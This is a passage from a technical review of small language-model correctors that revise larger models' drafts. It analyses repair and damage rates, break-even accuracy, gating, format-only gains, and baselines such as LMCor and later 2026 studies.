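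The GSM damage rate is also uncertain. The generator got only about 113 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems right, and the corrector changed about 39 of those to wrong answers. From sampling error alone, the true damage rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 43%, which puts the break-even accuracy between 28% and 40%. The GPT-3 experiments used an oracle gate, so they can't provide a damage rate.

### High accuracy magnifies small damage rates

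*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same equation to 29 open-weight models. Each model answered a question and then revised its answer without new information. The questions came from GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and dataset.

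The rates in the next table and the break-even figures are calculated from Zhang's counts of right and wrong answers before and after revision.

| Model and dataset | First answers right | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
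| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91% | −0.3 |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one spoiled right answers more than three times as often, yet it gained 25.5 points while the larger one lost about a point. Most of the smaller model's first answers were wrong, so it had few right ones to spoil. Phi-4-reasoning-plus spoiled only 2.5% of its right answers, but there were 1,220 of those and only 99 wrong ones. It made 27 repairs and spoiled 31 answers. (About half of its first answers came from reasoning that hit a length limit, so its rates might differ without the limit.)

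The wording of the request also changed the rates of damage and repair. On BoolQ, Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch answers increased damage more than repairs.

The equation doesn't depend on which model wrote the draft, so it also applies when a small corrector revises a large model's drafts. The measured rates may be different for that pair. A corrector trained for the task may fix more wrong answers than a model that just gets a second try, and a much smaller corrector may make more correct answers wrong.

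### What a gate has to achieve

Let a gate's hit rate, h, be the share of wrong drafts that it sends to the corrector, and its false-alarm rate, q, the share of right drafts that it sends. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − a)hr − aqd

where r and d now apply to the drafts the gate sends. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, use this equation, in different notation, to work out when a gate is worthwhile. The gain is positive only if

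h/q > ad / ((1 − a)r)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the generator is right on 80% of tasks and the corrector repairs 30% of wrong drafts but spoils 10% of right ones. The right-hand side is then 1.33, so to raise accuracy, the gate must send wrong drafts to the corrector at more than 1.33 times the rate at which it sends right ones. The table assumes that r and d stay the same whichever drafts the gate chooses.

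| Gate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Gained from repairs (points) | Lost to damage (points) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| Sends everything | 100% | 100% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 78.0% |
| Sends half at random | 50% | 50% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 79.0% |
| Moderate | 70% | 20% | 4.2 | 1.6 | 82.6% |
| Cautious | 30% | 2% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 81.6% |
| Oracle | 100% | 0% | 6.0 | 0 | 86.0% |

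A random gate shrinks the loss but can't turn it into a gain. Apart from the oracle gate, the cautious gate has by far the best ratio of hits to false alarms, but it gains less than the moderate gate because it misses most of the wrong drafts. Chen and colleagues count a gate as useful only if it gains at least one point. In one of their calculations, the first answers are right 74% of the time, revision fixes 28% of wrong answers and spoils 96% of right ones, and the gate's confidence score ranks a right answer above a wrong one 80% of the time. Even with the best threshold, the gain is only about a quarter of a point.

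A gate also has to predict whether the corrector can fix a wrong draft. Zhang points out that a model may be unsure of an answer and still fail to improve it on a second try. Sending such drafts to the corrector wastes computation, and if the gate selects mostly these, r will be lower than it was when measured on all wrong drafts.

Zhang trained gates to decide whether to revise an answer, using information available after the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the required format. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model revised everything, and 86.0% with the gate. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, revising everything raised accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%, and the gate added only 0.6 points more. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate left it at 56.1%.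 A gate therefore has to beat both keeping every first answer and revising every answer, because an improvement over the first answers may come from revision itself rather than from choosing when to revise.

Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every gate was tested on questions it hadn't been trained on. The counts of repaired and spoiled answers don't depend on the gates.

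### Using the break-even rule on each draft

We can also use the break-even rule to decide which individual drafts to correct. If r and d are about the same for all drafts, the gate should send a draft to the corrector when its estimated chance of being right is below r/(r + d). *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate based on this principle for questions about company finances.

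Their answers often contain several facts, so they score each required fact separately. The miss rate, m, is the share of required facts that a draft omits or gets wrong. Repair is worthwhile when

m ≥ d / (r + d)

This is the same break-even rule, with errors counted instead of right answers. Guo and colleagues estimated r and d by repairing every draft in a separate calibration set. The table gives averages over three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters.

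| Dataset | Repair rate | Damage rate | Miss rate needed for repair | Drafts sent to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinRank | 14.2% | 9.5% | 40.1% | 62.7% |
| Fin-RATE | 11.5% | 8.9% | 43.6% | 55.4% |
| FinQA | 6.8% | 8.1% | 54.3% | 44.1% |

The true miss rate is unknown in use, so the model that wrote the draft rereads it alongside the evidence and answers yes or no for each of five kinds of error, such as an omission or a number attached to the wrong year. A simple regression predicts the miss rate from these answers and features of the text, such as its length. The predictions correlate modestly with the true rate, at 0.51 on questions set aside for development.

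If the gate sends the draft on, the model is told which specific points to check and where the problem may be. The model can add up to 80 tokens or replace up to two passages covering at most 20% of the draft. If it proposes no valid edit, the draft stays unchanged.

The full system repaired 14.6% of missed facts and damaged 2.1% of correct ones. A single general request to check and revise the draft repaired 8.1% and damaged 6.7%. On FinQA, where answers are numbers, the general request lowered accuracy for all three models, while the full system raised it by about three points. The full system used 56% more tokens than the general request.

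The gate accounted for only part of this. Among the drafts it sent to repair, the system fixed 20.3% of missed facts and damaged 5.3% of correct ones. Dividing the overall rates by these shows that the gate sent roughly 72% of missed facts to repair (its hit rate), along with roughly 40% of correct ones (its false-alarm rate). Guo and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, and for Mistral-Small-24B on FinQA, the limit on edits mattered more than the gate. The draft scored 70.18% and the full system 72.97%. The score fell to 70.53% without the gate and to 68.96%, below the draft, without the limit on edits.

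The calibration may not reflect how well repairs work in use. Repairing every calibration draft recovered 10.8% of missed facts on average, but the gated system recovered 14.6% in the test. A gate can only reduce the number of repairs, so the calibration repairs must have been less effective or the calibration drafts harder to repair. If the calibration also underestimates how well repairs work in use, the gate may be too strict. The labels add uncertainty because the model that judged individual facts disagreed with people in about 8% of cases, while the damage rate was only 2.1%. Each model in these experiments also repaired its own drafts, so they did not test a small corrector on a larger model's drafts.

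### What access to evidence changes

A gate controls which drafts the corrector sees, but giving the corrector better evidence can change r and d themselves. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with speech transcripts, which a language model can correct from the text alone or with the recording too.

Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected both its own transcripts and those of separate speech recognizers. The table shows the share of error-free transcripts in which the corrector introduced at least one error.

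| Recordings | Own draft, text only | Own draft, with audio | Recognizer's draft, text only | Recognizer's draft, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian science sentences, synthetic speech | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

Without the recording, the corrector can judge only whether a phrase is plausible. In one case, it changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing", which is just as plausible. When given the recording, it kept "loss of hair".

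With the audio, Gemini repaired fewer words in its own drafts but more in a recognizer's. On medical dictation, repairs to the recognizer's drafts rose from 2.06% to 3.31% of the words in the reference transcripts, and one of them changed "see you soon" to "seizure". Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest that the recording adds little to what a model has already used for its own draft, but provides new evidence about another system's draft. If so, a separate corrector with access to the source would have a higher r as well as a lower d, and both raise its break-even accuracy.

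The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the audio, because the instructions also differed. The text-only instructions were stricter about making changes, so they probably don't explain the extra damage without audio. But some of them ruled out edits that the instructions with audio encouraged, so the increase in repairs with audio may be partly due to the wording. The pattern also didn't appear with Voxtral-Small-24B, which rarely edits when it has only text. Audio reduced the damage it did on medical dictation, but not consistently elsewhere.

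For written answers, the equivalent of the recording is a source document, a database or the output of a program. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on college-level materials science problems. Running Python code improved the results of many of the models that don't reason at length before answering. Asking these models to find and fix their own errors didn't reliably help and sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones.

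Evidence helps only if the corrector checks the right thing. Guo and colleagues describe a draft that gives the 2023 sales figure as the figure for 2024. A general check finds the number in the company's accounts and leaves the error in place. In another example, capital spending rises from $1,142 million to $1,284 million, and the draft correctly calls this a 12.4% increase. The check divides by the later figure instead of the earlier one and changes the answer to 11.1%.

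### Repairs that only change the format

Some apparent repairs only state an answer that the draft's reasoning had already reached. Automatic scoring usually looks for the final answer in a set format, so it marks a draft wrong if the draft hits its length limit before stating its answer. A revision that states the correct answer then counts as a repair.

Chen and colleagues separate these cases by dividing the change in accuracy into three parts:

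Δtotal = Δcontent + Δrecovered + Δlost

Δcontent is the net gain from tasks where the scorer can read both the draft and the revision. Δrecovered is the gain from unreadable drafts that became readable, correct answers, and Δlost is the loss from correct drafts that became unreadable. This breakdown was applied to 29 combinations of model, task and prompt, in which models of up to 12 billion parameters revised their own answers.

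For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, revision raised accuracy by 14.5 points, but only 0.7 of those points came from questions where both answers were readable. For Gemma-4-12B on MMLU, revision raised accuracy by 4.0 points, and no readable answer changed.

Format can also create an apparent loss. Revision lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K by 6.8 points with prompts that often left the revised answer cut off, but raised it by 1.0 point with better prompts. The change due to content was −0.3 points in both cases.

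An answer that goes from unreadable to readable may also have changed in substance, so Chen and colleagues ran a further check. They kept the text of each draft and revision fixed and forced the model to add a readable final answer. In the six cases where at least 8% of the drafts were unreadable, this removed 55% to 85% of the difference between the total change and the content part. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the 14.5-point gain shrank to 5.3 points. They don't know whether the rest comes from real corrections or from the forced answer, which gave the model another chance to respond.

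A small corrector could therefore show a high repair rate by doing little more than adding a missing answer line. Other methods can achieve that gain with less compute. In an exploratory test with Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K, prompting the model to finish with its answer recovered 63.5% of the unreadable drafts, while full revision recovered 19.2%.

Some of the gains in Zhang's study of 29 models may be of this kind. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B scored 40.9% before revision, while deepseek-math-7b-rl, a model a tenth of its size, scored 79.5%. This suggests that the set-up, rather than a lack of mathematical ability, lowered many of the first scores. Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0% may therefore overstate how much its reasoning improved.

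With format effects removed, Chen and colleagues found little use for a gate. In five of six tests of models with 0.8 or 2 billion parameters, revision changed 7% to 20% of the readable answers and lowered accuracy, and the models' confidence wasn't a good enough guide to which changes to keep. Larger models rarely changed the substance of their answers except on code and short factual questions. The results suggest that simply asking a very small model to revise is risky, but they don't show what a trained corrector could do, because none of these models had been trained as one.

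### Measuring the rates and setting the gate

Because r and d vary so much, anyone planning to use a corrector should measure them on the intended task.

1. Collect tasks with known answers that played no part in training the corrector or the gate. Have the generator write drafts with the same prompt and settings as in real use.
2. Set aside drafts with no readable answer. Try to fix these with a clearer format instruction or a request for the final answer, and count them separately.
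3. Run the corrector on every remaining draft, right or wrong. Count the repaired and spoiled drafts, then calculate r, d and the break-even accuracy.
4. Decide how bad a spoiled answer is compared with the benefit of a repaired one. If it counts c times as much, the break-even accuracy becomes r/(r + cd). With the Multitask rates and c = 5, it falls from 86% to 54%.
5. Choose the gate's threshold on one part of the data. On another part, compare the gate with keeping every draft and with correcting every draft, and use a simpler policy if the gate doesn't beat it.

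The sample has to contain enough right drafts and enough wrong ones. If the generator is right 90% of the time, 500 drafts include only about 50 wrong ones. A measured repair rate of 30% could then be off by about 13 points either way, so it's worth collecting extra tasks that the generator gets wrong. These extra tasks should count only towards the repair rate, r, because including them in a would understate the generator's accuracy.

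Measuring a small damage rate takes many right drafts. With this generator and a repair rate of 20%, correcting every draft improves accuracy only if the damage rate d is below 2.2%. Seeing no damage in 100 right drafts doesn't show that it is, since the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The measurements apply only to the system that produced them. On the same kinds of recordings, Gemini reduced the errors in about a quarter of its own faulty transcripts from text alone, while Voxtral did so in less than 4%. In the financial study by Guo and colleagues, the miss rate needed for repair varied more between datasets than between models. If the generator, corrector, prompt or type of task changes, a, r and d therefore need to be measured again, and the gate needs a new threshold.

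## Testing whether the pair beats each model alone

Repair and damage rates show whether a corrector raises the score, but not which of the two models is responsible for the gain. In *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026), GPT-4o-mini answered 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and Gemini 3 Flash then reviewed and revised the answers. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 87.4%, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.9% when it answered the same questions without a draft. When revising, it had mostly solved the questions itself, and the drafts gave it no measurable help.

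The reviewer in that pair was the stronger model. A small corrector is usually weaker than its generator overall, but training on thousands of examples of one task may make it the better model at that task. In that case, a large gain over the generator is to be expected and doesn't show that the small model corrected anything.

### What the pair has to beat

Let G be the generator's score, C the score of the small model after training on the same data to answer directly, and P the score of the pair. Papers usually report P − G. Using both models is worthwhile only if

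P > max(G, C)

Suppose the large model scores 60 alone (G), the small corrector scores 70 alone (C), and the pair scores 71 (P). The reported gain is 11 points, but a user who ran only the corrector would lose just one point and would not have to pay for the large model.

A pair that passes this test may still owe its gain to something other than correction. Each comparison below tests a different explanation.

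| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The small model, trained on the same examples to answer without a draft | The small model is simply better at the task |
| The generator, fine-tuned on the same examples | The data would have helped either model |
| The generator with extra samples and a vote, or with a better prompt | The gain comes from more computation or clearer instructions |
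| The corrector with an empty or unrelated draft | The corrector ignores what the draft contains |
| The corrector with the draft but without the task | The corrector only changes the style |

The first comparison matters most for a small corrector, and it is also cheap, because it needs no drafts at all.

### LMCor on four tasks

Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, made that first comparison on every task they studied. Their corrector, LMCor, was a T5-base model with 250 million parameters. The main generator was Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters, about 250 times as many.

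1. PaLM receives a few-shot prompt and writes five candidate answers, one by always choosing the most probable next token and four by random sampling.
2. T5 reads the task and all five candidates.
3. Fine-tuning adjusts T5's weights to make the dataset's reference answer more probable.

The corrector can choose a candidate, combine parts of several, or write something new. This method requires neither a value function nor an editor to revise the drafts. For the baseline, Vernikos and colleagues fine-tuned the same T5 model on the same data, but without the candidates.

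The four tasks were correcting grammar, describing a restaurant from a list of facts (E2E), summarizing a news article in one sentence (XSum), and translating English into German. For translation, the generator was XGLM, whose 2.9 billion parameters make it only about 12 times as large as the corrector. F0.5 measures how many edits are right and how many errors are caught, with more weight on getting edits right. ROUGE-2 and BLEU measure how many short word sequences the output shares with a reference text. Higher scores are better on all three.

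| Task and measure | Small model alone | Generator alone | Pair, one candidate | Pair, five candidates | Oracle's choice of candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, F0.5 | 59.38 | 59.92 | 62.47 | 62.48 | 63.88 |
| Data-to-text, ROUGE-2 | 45.3 | 35.1 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 37.1 |
| Summaries, ROUGE-2 | 16.98 | 10.50 | 16.41 | 16.50 | not reported |
| Translation, BLEU | 23.32 | 17.32 | 24.51 | 25.15 | 21.21 |

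The pair beats the generator on all four tasks, but only the grammar and translation results are good evidence of combined strengths. In grammar correction, the two models score almost the same alone and about 2.6 points more together. In translation, the pair is 1.8 points ahead of the small model and almost 8 ahead of the generator. (The paper's text puts the one-candidate pair 4.5 BLEU points above the best baseline, but its table gives a lead of only 1.2.)

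On data-to-text, the pair scores 10.5 points higher than PaLM alone but only 0.3 higher than T5 alone, so T5 could do nearly all of the apparent correction by itself. The tables have no error bars, so the 0.3 difference may be noise. On summarization, the corrector scored lower than T5 trained without PaLM's drafts, even though its training used about a million PaLM summaries for the dataset's 204,000 training examples. This surprised Vernikos and colleagues, because the corrector sees everything the baseline sees plus the drafts. They attribute the result to poor candidates and the difficulty of handling an article and several summaries in one long input.

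The available results for generators fine-tuned on the same data also show that the pair does not always do better. PaLM's developers had reported that a fine-tuned PaLM-62B scored 45.2 on data-to-text, slightly below the pair, but 18.5 on summaries, two points above it.

### What the candidates contribute

The oracle in the last column uses the reference answer to pick the candidate that needs the fewest edits to match it. In grammar correction it scores above the corrector, so choosing well among PaLM's sentences would have been enough to produce the whole gain. In data-to-text and translation the corrector scores well above the oracle, so it must be changing the text as well as choosing between candidates. A realistic method, which picks the candidate most similar to the others, gained less than a point on those two tasks and lost a point on grammar correction. So extra samples from the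 generator don't explain LMCor's results, at least with this way of choosing among them.

Giving LMCor five drafts instead of one made no difference in grammar correction and added 0.6 points in translation, 0.8 in data-to-text and 0.1 in summaries. With one draft, the pair scores below T5 alone in data-to-text, and the 0.8-point gain is enough to reverse that result. When LMCor reads a single draft, as most correctors in earlier sections do, the pair therefore beats each model alone on two of the four tasks.

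Vernikos and colleagues also trained a data-to-text corrector that saw PaLM's candidates but not the list of facts. It scored 44.5, while T5 with only the facts scored 45.3 and the corrector with both scored 45.6, so either input is nearly sufficient by itself. PaLM's drafts evidently contained most of the facts but lacked the wording typical of this dataset's descriptions, which T5 learned from the training examples. The corrector without the facts couldn't have solved the task from scratch, so it must have been rewriting PaLM's text. But this ability gains a user almost nothing, because the same small model does about as well when it starts from the facts.

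Which model is harder to beat depends on the amount of training data. With 1,000 grammar examples, the corrector beat the directly trained T5 by 15 points, because the candidates supplied much of what T5 had not yet learned, but PaLM alone beat them both. With 10,000 examples the corrector matched PaLM, and it needed more than that to beat both models. A large advantage over the small model in a low-data experiment may therefore mean only that the small model is poorly trained.

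More parameters had a similar effect to more data. When Vernikos and colleagues replaced T5-base with the 11-billion-parameter version for grammar correction, both the corrector and the directly trained model improved, and the gap between them shrank from 3 points to 0.5. At that size, T5 alone was better than the prompted PaLM-62B that wrote the candidates. Someone with the hardware to train an 11B model can get nearly all the benefit by training it directly, without generating five PaLM outputs per sentence.

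### Changing the generator under the same corrector

Another test of what the drafts contribute is to change the generator and keep the same corrector. If the final score hardly changes, most of the performance comes from the corrector. Vernikos and colleagues trained the grammar corrector on candidates from PaLM-62B and then gave it candidates from two other sizes of PaLM.

| Generator | Generator alone, F0.5 | Pair, one candidate | Pair, five candidates |
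|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-8B | 48.62 | 61.40 | 61.89 |
| PaLM-62B | 59.92 | 62.48 | 62.47 |
| PaLM-540B | 65.37 | 63.55 | 65.16 |

Moving from the 8B to the 62B generator improved the drafts by 11.3 points but the corrected sentences by only 0.6. With three different sets of examples in its prompt, PaLM-62B's drafts scored 59.9, 58.9 and 56.2. After correction they scored 62.5, 62.3 and 62.9, so the worst drafts led to the best result. Vernikos and colleagues rightly present this as robustness, but it also suggests that the corrector gains little from drafts by a stronger generator. The drafts do help, since even with PaLM-8B the pair beats T5 alone by 2.5 points.

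With PaLM-540B, the generator does better alone. The loss is only 0.2 points with five candidates, but 1.8 with one.

Vernikos and colleagues also tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, as the generator for data-to-text. Correction raised its ROUGE-2 score from 34.2 to 44.8, but T5 alone scored 45.3, so adding Codex did not improve on T5 by this measure. On ROUGE-L, which measures longer matching sequences, the pair scored 0.2 higher than T5 alone. Vernikos and colleagues count the ROUGE-2 gain over Codex as strong evidence of versatility.

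The opposite happened with Pegasus, a model built and fine-tuned for summarization. A corrector trained on its summaries scored 23.78 on ROUGE-2, compared with 23.88 for Pegasus alone and 16.98 for T5 alone. Other measures rose by up to 0.3 points. The pair's performance came almost entirely from the drafts, and the corrector barely changed their quality. So the same small model can rely heavily on drafts when they are good and hardly at all when they are poor.

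### Reading the 2022 results again

Welleck and colleagues also changed the generator under a small corrector, so their results allow the same check. On GSM, their set of grade-school word problems, GPT-3 with the corrector reached 24.30%, and the small GPT-Neo generator with the same kind of corrector reached 24.22%. Replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-3 therefore added almost nothing, about one more correct answer in 1,319 problems, so the rise from GPT-3's own 6.96% is very little evidence about correcting a large model. GPT-3 also added little on the easier Multitask problems, where the score was 80.00% with GPT-3 and 78.24% with GPT-Neo.

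With GPT-3 Instruct, by contrast, the pair reached 45.00% on GSM, above both GPT-3 Instruct alone (36.80%) and the small pair, so the two models do combine their strengths. It is less clear how, because under the oracle gate any second model that solves a few problems the first one missed will raise the score, whether or not it reads the draft. Suppose the small generator, which solves 8.57% of the problems, had attempted every problem that GPT-3 Instruct got wrong. If its successes were independent of GPT-3 Instruct's, the total would have been 36.80 + 0.632 × 8.57 ≈ 42.2%. In practice it would probably be lower, since both models tend to solve the easy problems. The remaining three points or more come from access to the draft and the extra training, and the experiment can't separate the two.

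Training GPT-Neo 1.3B to answer directly on all the correct programs the corrector saw, including those the corrector found itself, could separate the effect of correction from the effect of extra data. Welleck and colleagues don't report this baseline. They do quote a related result, in which a 2.7B GPT-Neo improved only from 18.80% to 19.50% after further training on programs it had sampled itself. This makes it less likely that extra data alone took the 1.3B system from 8.57% to 21.26%. But the 1.3B generator started from a much lower score, so it may have had more to gain from ordinary training.

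In the toxicity experiments, the corrected texts scored almost the same (0.023 to 0.027) whichever model wrote the drafts. A corrector that replaced every draft with a harmless sentence of its own would produce the same pattern. In the one printed example, about the insulted administration, the only words the revision shares with the draft are "administration" and "a".

The same system did keep its drafts in some of the keyword tasks. Given the draft "He waits for someone to look at him" and the missing word "stand", it wrote "He waits for someone to stand and look him in the eye." The difference may arise because adding a word leaves the rest of a sentence usable, whereas the insult is often the whole content of a toxic continuation.

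A simple way to test how much of the draft survives is to run the toxicity corrector once with the right draft and once with a draft written for another opening, then compare the toxicity scores and each revision's similarity to the right draft. If neither changes much, the large generator is unnecessary. Without such a test, the results support using the corrector to write safe continuations but provide little evidence about its use as an editor.

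### The test on newer models

Ning and colleagues designed their experiment for this question. Besides the generator alone, the reviewer alone and the pair, they gave the reviewer an empty draft in the usual format. For multiple-choice questions this was two meaningless reasons and an arbitrary letter, and for programming problems a stub of code that did nothing. The change from generator to pair then splits into three parts:

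P − G = (P − E) + (E − C) + (C − G)

E is the reviewer's score with the empty draft, and C is its score when it answers directly, in this case without extra training. The first part is the value of the draft's content, the second is the effect of the review format, and the third is the difference in ability between the models.

They also had the weaker model in each pair revise the stronger one's output, as a small corrector does. The developers don't disclose these models' sizes, so "weaker" refers only to their scores. HLE is a set of very hard expert questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

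| Test | Generator, then corrector | Generator alone | Corrector alone | Corrector, empty draft | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 77.3 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 72.2 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o-mini | 89.9 | 34.3 | 30.8 | 57.6 |
| HLE | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.0 | 14.2 | 13.5 | 16.4 |
| HLE | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 22.0 |
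| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 59.5 | 52.2 | 61.4 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o-mini | 43.7 | 28.2 | 26.5 | 51.6 |

On the multiple-choice tests, every pair scores higher than its corrector alone but lower than its generator alone. The drafts help the weaker model, by 27 points over an empty draft in the second row, but it still changes too many correct answers to wrong ones for the pair to match the generator. GPT-4o-mini started from drafts that were 89.9% correct and finished at 57.6%, so it must have changed at least 36% of the correct drafts to wrong answers. None of these models was trained as a corrector, and the instructions asked for the reviewer's own best answer, which does little to encourage copying the draft.

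On the programming problems, both pairs beat each of their members, but a better prompt let the stronger models beat the pairs. When Ning and colleagues gave these models the empty stub and asked them to improve it, GPT-5-mini scored 87.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 86.0%, far above either pair. They suggest that a stub encourages the model to complete the program around the solution, including the parts that read input and print output. If so, much of what a second model seems to add here is format repair that a user can get from the generator itself.

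Better evidence for a small trained model comes from mathematics. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to read eight solutions to a problem and write a final one, much as LMCor does. They used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. They tested the model on Qwen3-8B's solutions to problems from four competitions, with 30 problems each.

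| System | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B model trained to answer directly | 49.79 | 37.19 | 27.19 | 23.70 |
| 8B generator, one solution | 74.17 | 69.27 | 41.61 | 45.99 |
| 8B generator, majority vote of eight | 81.61 | 78.70 | 44.58 | 56.35 |
| 8B generator, untrained 1.7B model merging | 79.90 | 76.73 | 48.58 | 57.63 |
| 8B generator, trained 1.7B model merging | 82.38 | 79.70 | 53.01 | 60.66 |
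| At least one of eight solutions right | 85.57 | 83.54 | 61.67 | 65.47 |

The small model in the first row was trained on the same problems as the merging model. Even after this training, it is far worse than the generator at solving them, which rules out the explanation that undermined LMCor's summarization results. The pair also beats a majority vote, by about one point on the two AIME competitions and by four to eight points on the HMMT ones. Each set has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues don't include a baseline in which Qwen3-8B merges its own solutions.

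All the merged scores stay below the last row, so good selection could explain them without any correction. Zhao and colleagues report one case where all eight solutions were wrong and the small model still reached the right answer, but they don't count how often this happened. On solutions from a 1.7B generator, the small model's advantage over voting was largest when the solutions disagreed most.

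*Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with a larger difference in size. The smallest merging model had 0.5 billion parameters and took five solutions from a 7B generator as input. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was 45.5% for a single solution, 49.7% for a majority vote and 54.7% for the merging model. With solutions from Llama-3.1-8B instead, the same method beat a majority vote by only 0.7 points, so the benefit depends a good deal on which model generates the solutions.

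Liu and colleagues made the closest recent comparison for rewriting a single draft. The rewritten answers scored below the generator's own answers and near those of the small model alone. The generators were five to eight times as large as the correctors. None of these newer studies tests a trained corrector with a hundredth of the generator's parameters.

Two studies from 2026 made the same kind of comparison with small models that advise. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) had a 7B model suggest concepts to a frozen 32B model, on problems that the 32B model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Even before the 7B model was trained, its suggestions helped the 32B model solve 28.9% of these problems at least once in 128 new attempts. An identical 7B model, trained with the same algorithm and data to answer directly, solved fewer. Some of that 28.9% may be luck, since the 32B model could fail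 a problem 128 times and still solve it on a later try without help.

*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) also includes a comparison that most studies leave out, which is training the large model itself. On the Polyomino task, an 8B model trained to write complete solutions scored 41.63. Training an 8B model to guide a frozen 120B model raised the score to 83.19, and training the 120B model directly gave 83.72. Guidance from the 8B model thus provided nearly all the benefit of training the 120B model, a result the 8B model could not match alone.

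## How the gain changes as the generator improves

Better models have replaced most of the generators in published experiments, so anyone relying on an old result has to judge how well the corrector would work on better drafts. Correcting every draft changes the score by (1 − a)r − ad, where a is the generator's accuracy, r is the repair rate and d is the damage rate. A better generator raises a and may also change r and d.

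| Cause of a smaller gain | Effect |
|---|---|
| Fewer wrong drafts | 1 − a falls, so there is less to repair |
| More right drafts to damage | a rises, so the same damage rate costs more |
| Harder remaining errors | r falls |
| Errors that both models make | r falls |
| A corrector trained on another generator's mistakes | r may fall and d may rise |

If r and d stay the same, each extra point of generator accuracy lowers the gain by r + d points. With Welleck and colleagues' rates for Multitask, the gain falls by about 0.67 points, so a 10-point improvement in the generator raises the final score by only 3.3 points.

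When the generator is highly accurate, a corrector can cancel its own gain by spoiling only a few right drafts. A generator that solves 97% of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems leaves about 40 wrong drafts. If a corrector repairs 13% of them, it gains five problems. Spoiling five of the 1,279 right drafts, a damage rate of 0.4%, would cancel that gain.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-3 Instruct

Welleck and colleagues used the same small corrector on drafts from generators of very different accuracy, which lets us separate some of these causes. The repair rates below are calculated from their oracle-gated scores.

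| Test | Generator | Corrector trained on drafts from | Generator accuracy | Repair rate | Oracle-gated gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask | GPT-3 | GPT-Neo | 46.70% | 62% | 33.3 |
| Multitask | GPT-3 Instruct | GPT-Neo | 84.90% | 40% | 6.0 |
| Multitask | GPT-3 Instruct | GPT-3 Instruct | 84.90% | 52% | 7.9 |
| GSM | GPT-3 | GPT-Neo | 6.96% | 19% | 17.3 |
| GSM | GPT-3 Instruct | GPT-Neo | 36.80% | 13% | 8.2 |
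| GSM | GPT-3 Instruct | GPT-3 Instruct | 36.80% | 14% | 9.1 |

On Multitask, the gain from the corrector was 27.3 points smaller with GPT-3 Instruct than with GPT-3. GPT-3 Instruct got only 15% of the problems wrong, compared with 53% for GPT-3, so the gain would have fallen by 23.9 points even if the corrector had still repaired 62% of the wrong drafts. The lower repair rate accounts for the other 3.4 points. On GSM, having fewer wrong drafts to repair accounts for 5.6 of the 9.1 points lost, and the lower repair rate accounts for 3.6.

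Part of the fall in the repair rate could come from unfamiliar drafts, since the corrector had trained on GPT-Neo's mistakes. Retraining it on GPT-3 Instruct's own drafts added 1.85 points on Multitask and 0.92 on GSM. Because there were few wrong drafts left to repair, these small gains recovered about half of the lost repair rate on Multitask and about a quarter on GSM. The Multitask share is rough because it rests on only about nine extra problems.

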